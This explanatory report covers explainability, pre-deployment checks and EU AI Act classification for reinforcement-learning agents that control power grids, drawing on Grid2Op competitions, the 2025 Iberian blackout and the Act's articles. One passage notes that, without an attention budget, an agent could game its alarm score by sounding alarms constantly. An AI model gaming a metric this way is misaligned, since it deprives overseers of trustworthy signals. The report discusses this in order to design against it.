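# Explainability and pre-deployment checks for AI agents that control critical infrastructure

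## What a learned control agent is and what a grid operator answers for

A learned control agent is a computer program that reads measurements from a physical system, such as a power grid, and chooses an action, such as opening a switch, raising a generator's output, or doing nothing. It learns its rules by trial and error in a simulator, through a method called reinforcement learning, instead of having engineers write them. It usually stores these rules in a neural network that people cannot read directly. Explainability is the effort to make such rules readable. Pre-deployment checks are the tests, proofs and trial periods that come before the agent may act on real equipment. They belong together because someone has to answer for what the agent does, and because it can learn a spurious rule that scores well in the simulator by statistical accident but fails on the real system.

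In electricity that somebody is the transmission system operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage network.

### What the control room does

A transmission control room has to keep the grid within three sets of limits at all times, one of which is thermal. A current I through a line of resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so 10% more current produces about 20% more heat, and a hot line expands and sags. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) attributes the 2003 blackout in North America to a flashover from a sagging line to the ground. Engineers define line loading, ρ, as the current on a line divided by its thermal limit, so a value above 1 is an overload. A line that stays overloaded will disconnect or fail. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload another. Blackouts tend to grow out of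 such cascades. Operators can only change the network or what flows into it; they can't send power from a chosen plant to a chosen town, because physical laws determine how the power divides among the lines.

Voltage must also stay within limits. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, sets a band of 90 to 105 per cent of the reference voltage for continental Europe's 300 to 400 kV network. Reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing net work, keeps the voltage up, and a shortage of it can cause voltage collapse. Generation also has to match consumption. In Europe, frequency drops below 50 Hz when generation falls short and rises above it when there is too much. The standard range in continental Europe is 0.05 Hz either way, and according to Kelly and colleagues, a deviation of about 2 Hz would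 probably bring down a whole grid.

A grid can be within all of these limits and still breach one after a single fault. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that after the loss of any one component, the rest can cope without breaching a limit. For example, if two identical parallel lines are each loaded to 0.6 and one trips, the other's load rises to 1.2, which is over its limit. EU rules require operators to simulate the failures on a prepared list at least every 15 minutes. If one of those failures would breach a limit even after the available remedies, the grid is in the "alert state", although no limit has been breached yet. The N-1 rule does allow a line to exceed its limit briefly after a fault, provided the operator has a remedy ready and enough time to apply it.

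The remedies differ a good deal in cost and speed. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the cost of switching as negligible and distinguishes two forms: taking a line in or out of service, and splitting a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to busbars, conductors that serve as common connection points. With everything on one busbar, the substation acts as one node of the network. If the operator moves some elements to a second busbar, the substation becomes two nodes, and flows shift across the region. Switching carries a risk of failure or short-circuit, which EU rules require operators to weigh. Redispatch means instructing (and paying) generators to change their output, which can take hours if a plant has to start up. Operators correct voltage by adjusting reactive power, for example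 with capacitors or a generator's settings. They can also shed load, which means cutting off some consumers to save the supply of the others.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from the French grid operator RTE, describes how engineers try out remedies by hand in a simulation tool and rely mainly on experience to choose which ones to try. Gaining that experience on an unfamiliar system can take months. Meanwhile, wind and solar power make flows more variable, so familiar remedies may stop working. The practical case for an agent is that it could quickly search many switching options, including ones that nobody in the room would think of. Marot, Rozier and colleagues still reject full autonomy because, they argue, only humans can at present take responsibility for such a system and explain what they did with it.

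The European Commission's regulation also makes each transmission operator legally "responsible for managing operational security violations". Regional coordination bodies may recommend remedies, but the operator decides whether to follow them and stays responsible for the security of its area. The operator would presumably also stay responsible if an agent recommended switching actions, so its engineers would need grounds for accepting the agent's advice.

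### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a loop. At step t the agent receives the state of the grid, s_t, as a list of numbers: line loadings, generator outputs, demand, which element sits on which busbar. It chooses an action, a_t. The simulator works out the next state and returns a reward, a single number that scores what happened. The loop then repeats until the scenario ends or the simulated grid blacks out, and another scenario begins. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. What the whole procedure tries to make as large as possible is this quantity:

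$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The term r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The sum runs from the first step of the scenario, 0, to the last, T. E_π means the average over all the ways events could unfold while the agent follows policy π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power t makes later rewards count for less.

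The choice of γ is a decision about foresight. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained an agent with γ = 0.99. At one decision every five minutes, that value gives a reward six hours ahead about half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a day ahead less than 6 per cent. (Their training skipped calm periods, so in practice their agent's steps stretched over more clock time than this.)

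Engineers express their intentions through the reward, and small changes to it can affect the agent's performance. Dmitruka and Freivalds rewarded safe operation, spare line capacity and longer survival, and penalised overloads, illegal actions and system failure. A simpler reward can work better. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used six different rewards to train one type of agent, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future actions. With a reward for survival alone, the agent at its best kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 with a reward that combined several goals. The reward formula has no term for a breaker or the N-1 rule. Training won't prepare the agent for the loss of a line if neither the reward nor the scenarios include one.

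Agents learn by trial and error, so they are trained in a simulator. In the same experiments, an agent already trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, lasted an average of 89 steps, or about seven and a half hours, before the grid failed. An agent that did nothing lasted 847 steps, or almost three days. On a real network, each of these failures would have been a blackout, and an agent early in its training is unlikely to do better. Training also takes a lot of experience. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained for 200,000 steps, which at five minutes each is nearly two years of grid time, and theirs was a short run. Historical records cannot replace the simulator because they show only the results of what operators did, and an agent also has to learn what other actions would have led to.

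### The standard test bed

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, and grew out of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, which RTE launched in 2019. The series began on a small grid. In the version that Grid2Op's *Available environments* describes, this grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Time advances in five-minute steps. The grid's dataset holds 1,004 scenarios, each with its own demand and generation over time, and Zetto and colleagues ran them for 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated time.

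Under the default rules, the agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line at each step. It can't change the same equipment again until a cooldown has passed. Software called a power-flow solver computes the resulting currents from the laws of circuits. The simulator disconnects a line that has been overloaded for too long or too heavily, as protection equipment would. The game ends when a load or a generator loses its connection or the grid breaks into separate pieces.

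Dmitruka and Freivalds gave their agent 219 switching actions to choose from, but the effects of successive actions accumulate. The 14-substation grid has 1,397,519,564 possible configurations, according to Grid2Op's introductory notebook, and the 36-substation grid of a later competition has around 10²¹. An engineer could not list these configurations, let alone try them all before a line overheats.

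*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which over 300 participants could train their agents on hundreds of simulated years of data. The organisers then tested each agent on 24 hidden scenarios, each a week long. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching the result of taking no action scored 0, and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more for lower operating cost. In one track, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random moments, and the winning agent averaged 59.26. Agents have since improved, at least on the small grid, where the best agent from Zetto and colleagues survived 98.43 per cent of the available time. They consider the benchmark effectively solved.

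That figure does not measure readiness for a control room. In these competitions the simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, so the agent has to manage only one of the operator's three sets of limits. Van der Sar and colleagues also point out that the default rules correspond to N-0, which means they anticipate no failures. An agent could therefore keep every line's loading below 1 and get full marks while leaving the grid in what EU rules call the alert state. The opponent partly addresses this by causing some failures, but surviving those attacks does not show that an agent could survive the loss of any component at any time. The organisers also drew the hidden scenarios from the same statistical distribution as the validation scenarios on which teams tuned their agents. This guards against agents that have memorised particular weeks, but not against agents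 that rely on a pattern that all the artificial weeks share and real ones lack.

Grid2Op does what its makers designed it to do. Its documentation describes it as a research test bed that nobody has tested in production. The competition organisers expected industrial use to take the form of a system that recommends actions to operators.

### Why people call the agent a black box

The rule an agent learns in training is stored in a neural network. Dmitruka and Freivalds's agent has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. There are 65,536 weights between the two layers, and another 56,064 connect the second layer to the scores of the 219 actions. Anyone who has the file can print all the weights and, with enough patience, work out exactly how the agent would respond to a given state.

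The network is called a "black box" because its workings are hard to understand, not because they are secret. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (Butt and Schäfer, 2024) attributes this difficulty to the many simple units that combine into a system so complex that even its designers cannot follow how inputs turn into an output. The paper contrasts this with linear regression, where each coefficient shows how much one input contributes. No single weight in the network means "split substation 8 when line 11 is nearly full". The network as a whole may behave that way under some conditions, but finding those conditions takes much more work than reading the weights.

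A trained network is hard to check partly because of its size, but also because its weights have no meaning assigned in advance. Training sets them to whatever values earned reward. A power-flow solver also handles a great many numbers, but engineers trust it because its equations express circuit laws that they can check one at a time.

An experienced engineer is easier to trust than an unexplained agent, even though much of the engineer's job rests on intuition and is also partly opaque. Colleagues can question an engineer before and after a decision, EU rules require certification for real-time work, and the engineer knows things about the grid that no reward function contains. An unexplained agent has only a track record in a simulator. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that such a controller is hard to trust when its action may set off a cascade, or when someone will have to justify that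 action afterwards.

### One decision or the whole policy

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Suppose line 11 is at 0.96 and the agent proposes to split substation 8. The engineer on shift wants to know why the agent chose this action and why it did not choose another, which Butt and Schäfer call a counterfactual explanation. A useful answer covers the present state and states close to it. For example, the engineer might learn that the agent would have made no change to the grid if line 11 had been at 0.90.

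Someone who has to approve the agent before it enters service needs to know in which states it will split substation 8, including states that have never occurred, and whether it would ever do so while a neighbouring line is out for maintenance. The answers depend on the policy, the complete mapping from states to actions, and explanations of single decisions do not provide them, however many there are. The 1,004 scenarios of the small grid, at 8,064 steps each, contain about eight million time steps. Even a correct explanation for every one of them would not show what the agent does in other states. A spurious rule can also go unnoticed when decisions are examined one at a time, because each decision it produces may look sensible on its own.

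If the whole policy is written in a readable form, such as a set of if-then tests, anyone can find the reason for a decision by following the tests for that state. But a faithful version may contain far more tests than a person can take in, and a version short enough to read may leave out an exception that an approver needed to see.

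## Deciding what the agent must explain, to whom and how fast

Before anyone picks a method for explaining an agent, someone has to write down who will read the explanation, which question it must answer, and how long the reader has. Butt and Schäfer point out that experts may want to know which inputs mattered, while laypeople want something they can act on. The people around a grid agent are all experts, but their needs still differ, largely because some have seconds to read an explanation and others have months.

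### Three readers

The dispatcher, the engineer on shift, has to accept or override a proposed action and wants to know whether it is right for the current state of the grid. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, had operators think aloud in two sessions in a control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. As a problem came closer to real time, the forecast became more certain and the operators had less time. A day ahead, they can compare plans for several weather forecasts without committing to any. For an unplanned outage, the authors propose a design in which the operator sets some constraints, a computer spends less than five minutes searching for remedies, and the operator picks one.

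Operators already use most of those minutes. *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) reports eye-tracking of two operators in training scenarios at Australia's energy market operator, where each workstation has seven screens. One operator took 2.5 minutes to investigate a single alarm, checking the alarm list first, then a network diagram, market data and the control software. An explanation adds to this work unless it replaces some of the checking.

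The engineer who approves the agent before deployment must check whether its rules make physical sense, and can take weeks or months to examine the whole policy, which nobody can do during a shift. Eric Veith, a computer scientist who trains grid agents, says in the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* that his group wants to see which sensor thresholds lead to which decision, so that it can tell whether the agent "has been fooled by a statistical anomaly during learning".

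After a failure, the investigator asks why the agent acted as it did and whether another action would have prevented the damage. Time is rarely short, but the data may be inaccurate or incomplete. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, a panel of 49 experts took five months to publish the sequence of events and almost eleven to publish the causes, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel relied on data from a wide range of providers, and its media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), does not guarantee that these data are accurate or complete.

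An engineer can easily rerun a learned agent's decision and get the same result if the operator has stored the measurements the agent received, the exact version of its weights and any random numbers used in choosing the action. An investigator can then change one measurement at a time and see when the action changes, although rerunning the decision doesn't in itself explain it. The log should also show what the dispatcher saw and whether they overrode the agent.

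### When there are only seconds

The same blackout shows how little time a cascade can leave. According to ENTSO-E's briefing, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:19 the frequency was falling and the peninsula had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds.

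The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before led to a blackout in the European system. Some of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, and the rise disconnected more plants. The Spanish operator had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. According to Power Magazine, some of the reactors had been disconnected minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting off consumers also lightens the load on lines, which tends to push voltage up.

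Nobody could have read an explanation in those 24 seconds, since a trained operator may need 2.5 minutes for one alarm. But an agent might not have saved the grid. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, argues that reactors are static devices and could not have made up for the dynamic voltage control that some generators failed to provide. ENTSO-E found several interacting causes. Agents trained on the standard test bed don't control voltage at all, and no historical record contained a similar event for an agent to learn from. The panel's final report calls for a detailed analysis of activating reactors automatically, as Enlit reports. If a learned agent ever does that job, it will act before anyone has read its explanation.

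Butt and Schäfer want explanations even for emergency control that is too fast for people, because the agent's actions have to convince operators and because someone may have to investigate the damage. For such actions, then, the explanation has to reach the approving engineer in advance and the investigator afterwards. A requirement could sort the agent's actions by the time available:

| Time to act | Example | What people need before the action |
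|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Voltage rising in a cascade | The approving engineer has examined the rule and its limits; the dispatcher knows when the agent may act alone |
| Minutes | Overload after an unplanned outage | The dispatcher sees the reason, the predicted effect and the main alternative at a glance |
| Hours to a day | Congestion in tomorrow's forecast | The dispatcher can compare several plans and question each one |

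### Who can answer for the agent

Approval before deployment matters more when a dispatcher can check less, and operators object on principle to approving black boxes. Logemann and Veith give the reason in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*: "no responsibility can be taken for an unknown control system that cannot be validated". The operator answers for the grid, and so for any controller it connects to the grid. It must therefore be able to establish beforehand what the controller will and won't do. Nobody can do this for an ordinary neural network, because nobody can accurately explain how the full range of possible inputs maps to outputs. By this argument, such models are unacceptable in critical infrastructure.

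Their hard case is voltage control, where the limits must never be breached, even in states that no test has visited. They are dissatisfied with decision trees built from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which can only cover what the agent has done so far, so they convert the network itself into an equivalent tree. RTE engineers Marot, Rozier and colleagues think an assistant must also keep it clear who is in charge and be interpretable enough for operators to explain the resulting decisions themselves.

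The argument makes a good case for validation but a weaker one for explanation, because it assumes that nobody can validate a controller that nobody can explain. An engineer might prove that a network never leaves certain limits without being able to read a single rule in it. Even reading every rule might not show whether the simulator that produced them resembles the grid. Logemann and Veith also acknowledge that it is hard to give guarantees over a longer period, as opposed to for a single decision.

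### An agent that signals low confidence

On an ordinary shift, the dispatcher can closely examine only a few of the agent's decisions. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, wanted the agent to pick out the decisions that needed a human. They added this task to the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, which drew 100 participants. The agent still had to run a simulated grid for a week at a time, but it could now also send an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions. Each alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid.

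No human dispatcher took part. A number called the attention budget, α, stood in for one. It changes at every five-minute step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm}\\ \min\left(3,\ \alpha_t+\tfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each alarm uses 1 unit of the agent's attention budget, and the agent can't send one with less than 1 unit left. A day without alarms (288 steps) restores 1.5 units, up to a maximum of 3, so the budget takes 16 hours to recover from one alarm. Without this limit, an agent could protect its score by sounding the alarm all the time, and dispatchers would soon ignore it.

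An agent that got through the week received an alarm score of 100. If the grid failed without a valid alarm, the score was −200. To be valid, an alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, since a later one leaves no time to study the problem and an earlier one isn't specific enough. A valid alarm sent d minutes ahead scored

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-d|}{25}\right)\times F$$

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. The ideal warning time was thus 35 minutes. (The published scores for individual scenarios fit this formula only if the fraction is squared, which makes it more lenient: an alarm ten minutes off the ideal loses 16 per cent instead of 40.) The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total and the cost of operating the grid the other 70.

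The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 test scenarios. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and SupremaciaChina in four of its eight. Judging by the individual scores, only one of these nine alarms earned credit for the right area. That is fewer than random guessing among three areas would be expected to get, though nine alarms is a small sample. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the best-timed alarm came just ten minutes before the collapse. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent is trustworthy enough yet.

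The difference between the two lay partly in when they sent alarms. Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none of them would relieve the overload. SupremaciaChina reacted more readily to any overload, and it had too little budget to send an alarm 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd_silly. In one January scenario, it sent its last alarm more than an hour before the failure and then ran out of budget. A dispatcher would have received no further alarms while it made a long series of switching actions, apparently without any plan, that took the grid far from its normal layout.

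A follow-up experiment raises a problem for the whole approach, because the same alarm worked less well with a more capable agent. The organisers wrote a simple rule that fires when one line is out of service and another is overloaded, and attached it to two different agents. None of the runs reached the end of its scenario. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a more capable agent that simulated many remedies before choosing one. The organisers then had the rule simulate the loss of each line that the opponent program might attack, which raised the figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the simple problems, so its remaining failures are complicated ones that a monitor with simple rules is bad at foreseeing, and better agents may therefore need better alarms. AI4REALNET (2026), an EU research project on AI for critical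 infrastructure, still lists an alarm function in its assistant.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An alarm gets the dispatcher to look at the screen, but there seems to be no controlled trial with grid dispatchers that tests whether an explanation then leads to a better decision. Evidence from control rooms is mostly about design. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes TenneT's GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. The tool uses optimisation to propose several plans for managing congestion and leaves the operator in full control. Koster and colleagues report that it presents evidence for and against each option, and they argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That effect is plausible, but their think-aloud sessions did not measure it. AI4REALNET has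 at least planned to measure how such tools affect operators. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes the project's evaluation framework, which has 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for assessing workload and trust.

The controlled studies come from other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two of them and defined an explanation's value as how much it changed people's accuracy. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but their value was very different in the other task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. The paper recommends testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. In a control room, that would rule out telling a dispatcher that line 11 is heavily loaded when the screen already shows it.

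*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), the original study of positive and negative texts, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This over-reliance is the more troubling result for an approver.

An approver also cannot assume that a popular explanation format will work. In a user study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactual explanations generally lowered people's understanding of the interface. Twelve participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, and six said something similar of the counterfactual ones. Counterfactual explanations look ideal for a dispatcher deciding whether to override the agent, and the result may not carry over to that setting because grid states are very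 different from loan applicants' data. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose findings on trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

Because the evidence is mixed, an operator would do better to test its own dispatchers on its own training simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) offers a usable design. The study randomly divided 70 online participants into 37 who received explanations of a reinforcement learning agent's failures and 33 who did not. It compared how well the two groups recognised the causes, how much they trusted the agent and how much mental effort they needed. A grid trial should also include some wrong recommendations and count how often dispatchers accept them. Trust ratings alone would mislead, because an explanation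 does harm if it raises trust in a wrong recommendation. Marot, Rozier and colleagues also describe a slower danger that a short trial would miss, in which staff rely on persuasive recommendations for so long that they lose the expertise they need when the system fails.

### Whether the agent needs to be readable at all

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case against opaque models. She argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards must be wrong somewhere if it is simpler than the model, because otherwise it could replace the model. The person relying on the explanation won't know where it is wrong. She also argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are well structured and meaningful. Line loadings and generator outputs are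 inputs of that sort, so on her view an operator should try hard to build an interpretable controller before accepting an opaque one.

Much of her evidence concerns single predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A grid agent makes long sequences of decisions, and in the 2021 competition it had more than 70,000 discrete actions to choose from. It is not yet known whether a policy short enough to read can choose well among so many. A readable rule can also be wrong for the situation. Load shedding follows one of the simplest rules in grid control, but when it ran on 28 April 2025 it did not help, because the rule was meant for a different kind of emergency.

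The alternative is to accept an opaque network if a proof shows that it stays within fixed limits, or if a separate program blocks unsafe actions. Marot and colleagues allow that a perfect agent could be credible without being transparent. No agent is perfect, so in practice the requirement is only that its mistakes stay tolerable. This approach would meet much of Logemann and Veith's demand for validation. It also suits actions that have to happen within seconds, when a readable policy wouldn't help the dispatcher.

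But the limits cover only what engineers think to list. The panel called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, and someone drawing up limits a month earlier could easily have left out the conditions that caused it. Limits on single actions also don't rule out a bad sequence of actions. The simulator's rules allowed every move in SupremaciaChina's long drift away from the normal layout. An investigator who learns that the agent stayed within its limits still doesn't know why it acted.

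An opaque agent is hardest to justify when it only recommends actions and a dispatcher has minutes to decide. If two proposed actions are both within the limits, the limits don't help the dispatcher choose between them. To override the agent sensibly, the dispatcher needs to know what the agent's choice depends on or have an independent way to compare the two actions, such as simulating both.

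## What laws and sector guidance require

The law partly determines whether an operator may use an agent whose workings nobody can interpret. In the European Union, the main text is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of those duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it. A grid operator that trains and uses its own agent is both. An approver has to check first whether the agent is high-risk, because the Act's rules on transparency, human oversight and robustness apply only to high-risk systems.

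### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program can therefore do important work in a grid control room without being high-risk, if it is not intended as a safety component.

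The European Union's *Recital 55*, which explains point 2, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A power grid, however, does need voltage control to function. Read literally, the recital makes a controller harder to class as a safety component the more the grid depends on it, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

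The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify, but a further paragraph overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out that the provider determines the intended purpose, but under the override, describing an agent as an optimiser does not exclude it if its failure would endanger health and safety.

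The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the Omnibus took effect, focus primarily on whether the system itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude systems that merely inform, support or optimise. They also treat a system as high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under the EU's directive on the resilience of such entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) concludes that the same system would fall outside point 2 if used by an operator without that status. Operators need not disclose their status, so a supplier may not know which ones have it, but an operator can demand a compliant system in its purchase contract.

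None of this guidance is final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's article, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The article says market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, will probably start from the Commission's interpretation anyway, so a provider who departs from it needs written reasons.

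### Where a voltage-control agent falls

An agent that switches shunt reactors automatically would do the job that Spanish staff were doing by hand on 28 April 2025. Member states can identify certain electricity entities as critical, including transmission system operators. If the operator has that status, the only remaining question is whether the agent is a safety component.

The Commission's electricity examples don't include a voltage controller. The nearest example is from road traffic, where a system that monitors vehicles and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering changes is not. The draft's list of safety functions includes limiting physical damage by controlling how the infrastructure behaves. An agent that connects reactors to stop a dangerous rise in voltage seems to fit that description.

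A provider could argue, to the contrary, that a blackout is a loss of service, not physical damage. The draft gives this some support, because it excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. The Commission reasons that there is no direct link between the forecast and the harm, which is harder to argue for an agent that operates the switches itself.

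The other argument is that a backup would prevent the harm. The European Commission wants the assessment to take account of any redundant system that directly protects the infrastructure and could do this. Nearly all high-voltage equipment has automatic protection, so this could remove many agents from the high-risk class. But equipment that protects a single plant does not necessarily prevent a grid failure, as the Iberian blackout showed. A provider who relies on a backup should have to show that the backup would contain the agent's errors across the whole network.

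The answer may differ for an agent whose stated purpose is to cut energy losses while separate equipment keeps the voltage within its limits. That purpose is optimisation, and the agent is probably outside the class if even its worst action could not endanger anyone. Under the Omnibus, the provider has to examine that worst action as well as the stated purpose.

The rules are least settled for agents that only recommend actions. According to the Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. Yet it excludes a system that warns the control room of coming outages, partly because the system does not act on its own and only adds to the operator's options. The draft also treats a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator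 to check. These examples could support classifying an agent that recommends splitting a substation to relieve an overload as either high-risk or not high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help site, repeats both examples without reconciling them.

Article 6(3) separately exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that. Splitting an agent into modules doesn't qualify it for the exemption either, because the Commission assesses modules that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A provider who claims the exemption must document the assessment and register the system. Authorities can fine a provider who misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

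Under the draft, point 2 does not cover AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, but it could cover AI in a nuclear plant's ordinary electrical equipment.

On balance, an operator should plan for the duties that apply to high-risk systems if its agent will switch voltage equipment without waiting for a person. Preparing for them unnecessarily means some extra paperwork, but an operator that learns only after training that they apply might have to redesign the agent, because some of the duties concern how it is built.

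### What the Act demands of a high-risk agent

Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features that help explain the output. For the reactor-switching agent, useful instructions would state which network layouts and voltage ranges the provider tested, and what the agent does when a measurement is missing. Article 13 does not require a policy that an engineer can read from end to end. A screen that shows the dispatcher the reason for each action might satisfy it, even if the approving engineer could not tell what the agent would do in an untested state.

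Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able, to the extent appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse what it does, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require human approval of every action, so an agent can act within seconds, but oversight then has to consist mainly of deciding when the agent may run and when to switch it off.

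Stopping a voltage agent leaves the reactors as they are while the voltage may still be rising, so it may not produce a safe state, whereas stopping a factory robot usually does. The provider would have to specify what takes over, such as a conventional automatic controller or a dispatcher with enough time to act.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must cope as far as possible with errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. A spurious rule is a robustness problem, but the article prescribes no test that would find one and sets no numerical levels. Accuracy is also hard to apply to a control agent, since several actions may keep the grid safe and there is often no single correct one to compare with.

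Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it enters service. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are fixed in advance and suit the system's purpose, but the provider chooses the thresholds. European standards are supposed to make such duties more concrete, but they are late, which the Omnibus recitals cite as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

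Under Article 43, the provider of a point 2 system assesses its own compliance through internal control, and no outside body has to check the result. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. The recitals to the Omnibus are consistent with this, since the only Annex III systems for which they provide codes for outside assessors are biometric. A grid operator that trains its own agent will therefore certify its own work, although the authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards. The approving engineer may be the only person outside the development team to examine the agent before it goes live, so that engineer's freedom to refuse approval matters a good deal.

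Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it exempts critical infrastructure systems (Annex III, point 2). Someone who loses power because an agent shed load in their district therefore cannot use it to ask why. The Act does require that deployers be able to interpret these systems' output.

### When the duties begin

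The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change. State-owned grid operators would need to establish whether they count as public authorities.

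According to the recitals, the exemption for existing systems also covers new units of the same design, which need no new certification if one unit of that type and model was lawfully in service before the date. For a learned agent, it is unclear what counts as a change of design. An operator may retrain its agent every year as the grid gains lines and wind farms, changing every weight but keeping the neural network's structure. The agent could then behave very differently from the version that was originally approved. A cautious operator would seek new approval whenever retraining changes the agent's policy, even if the law turns out not to require it.

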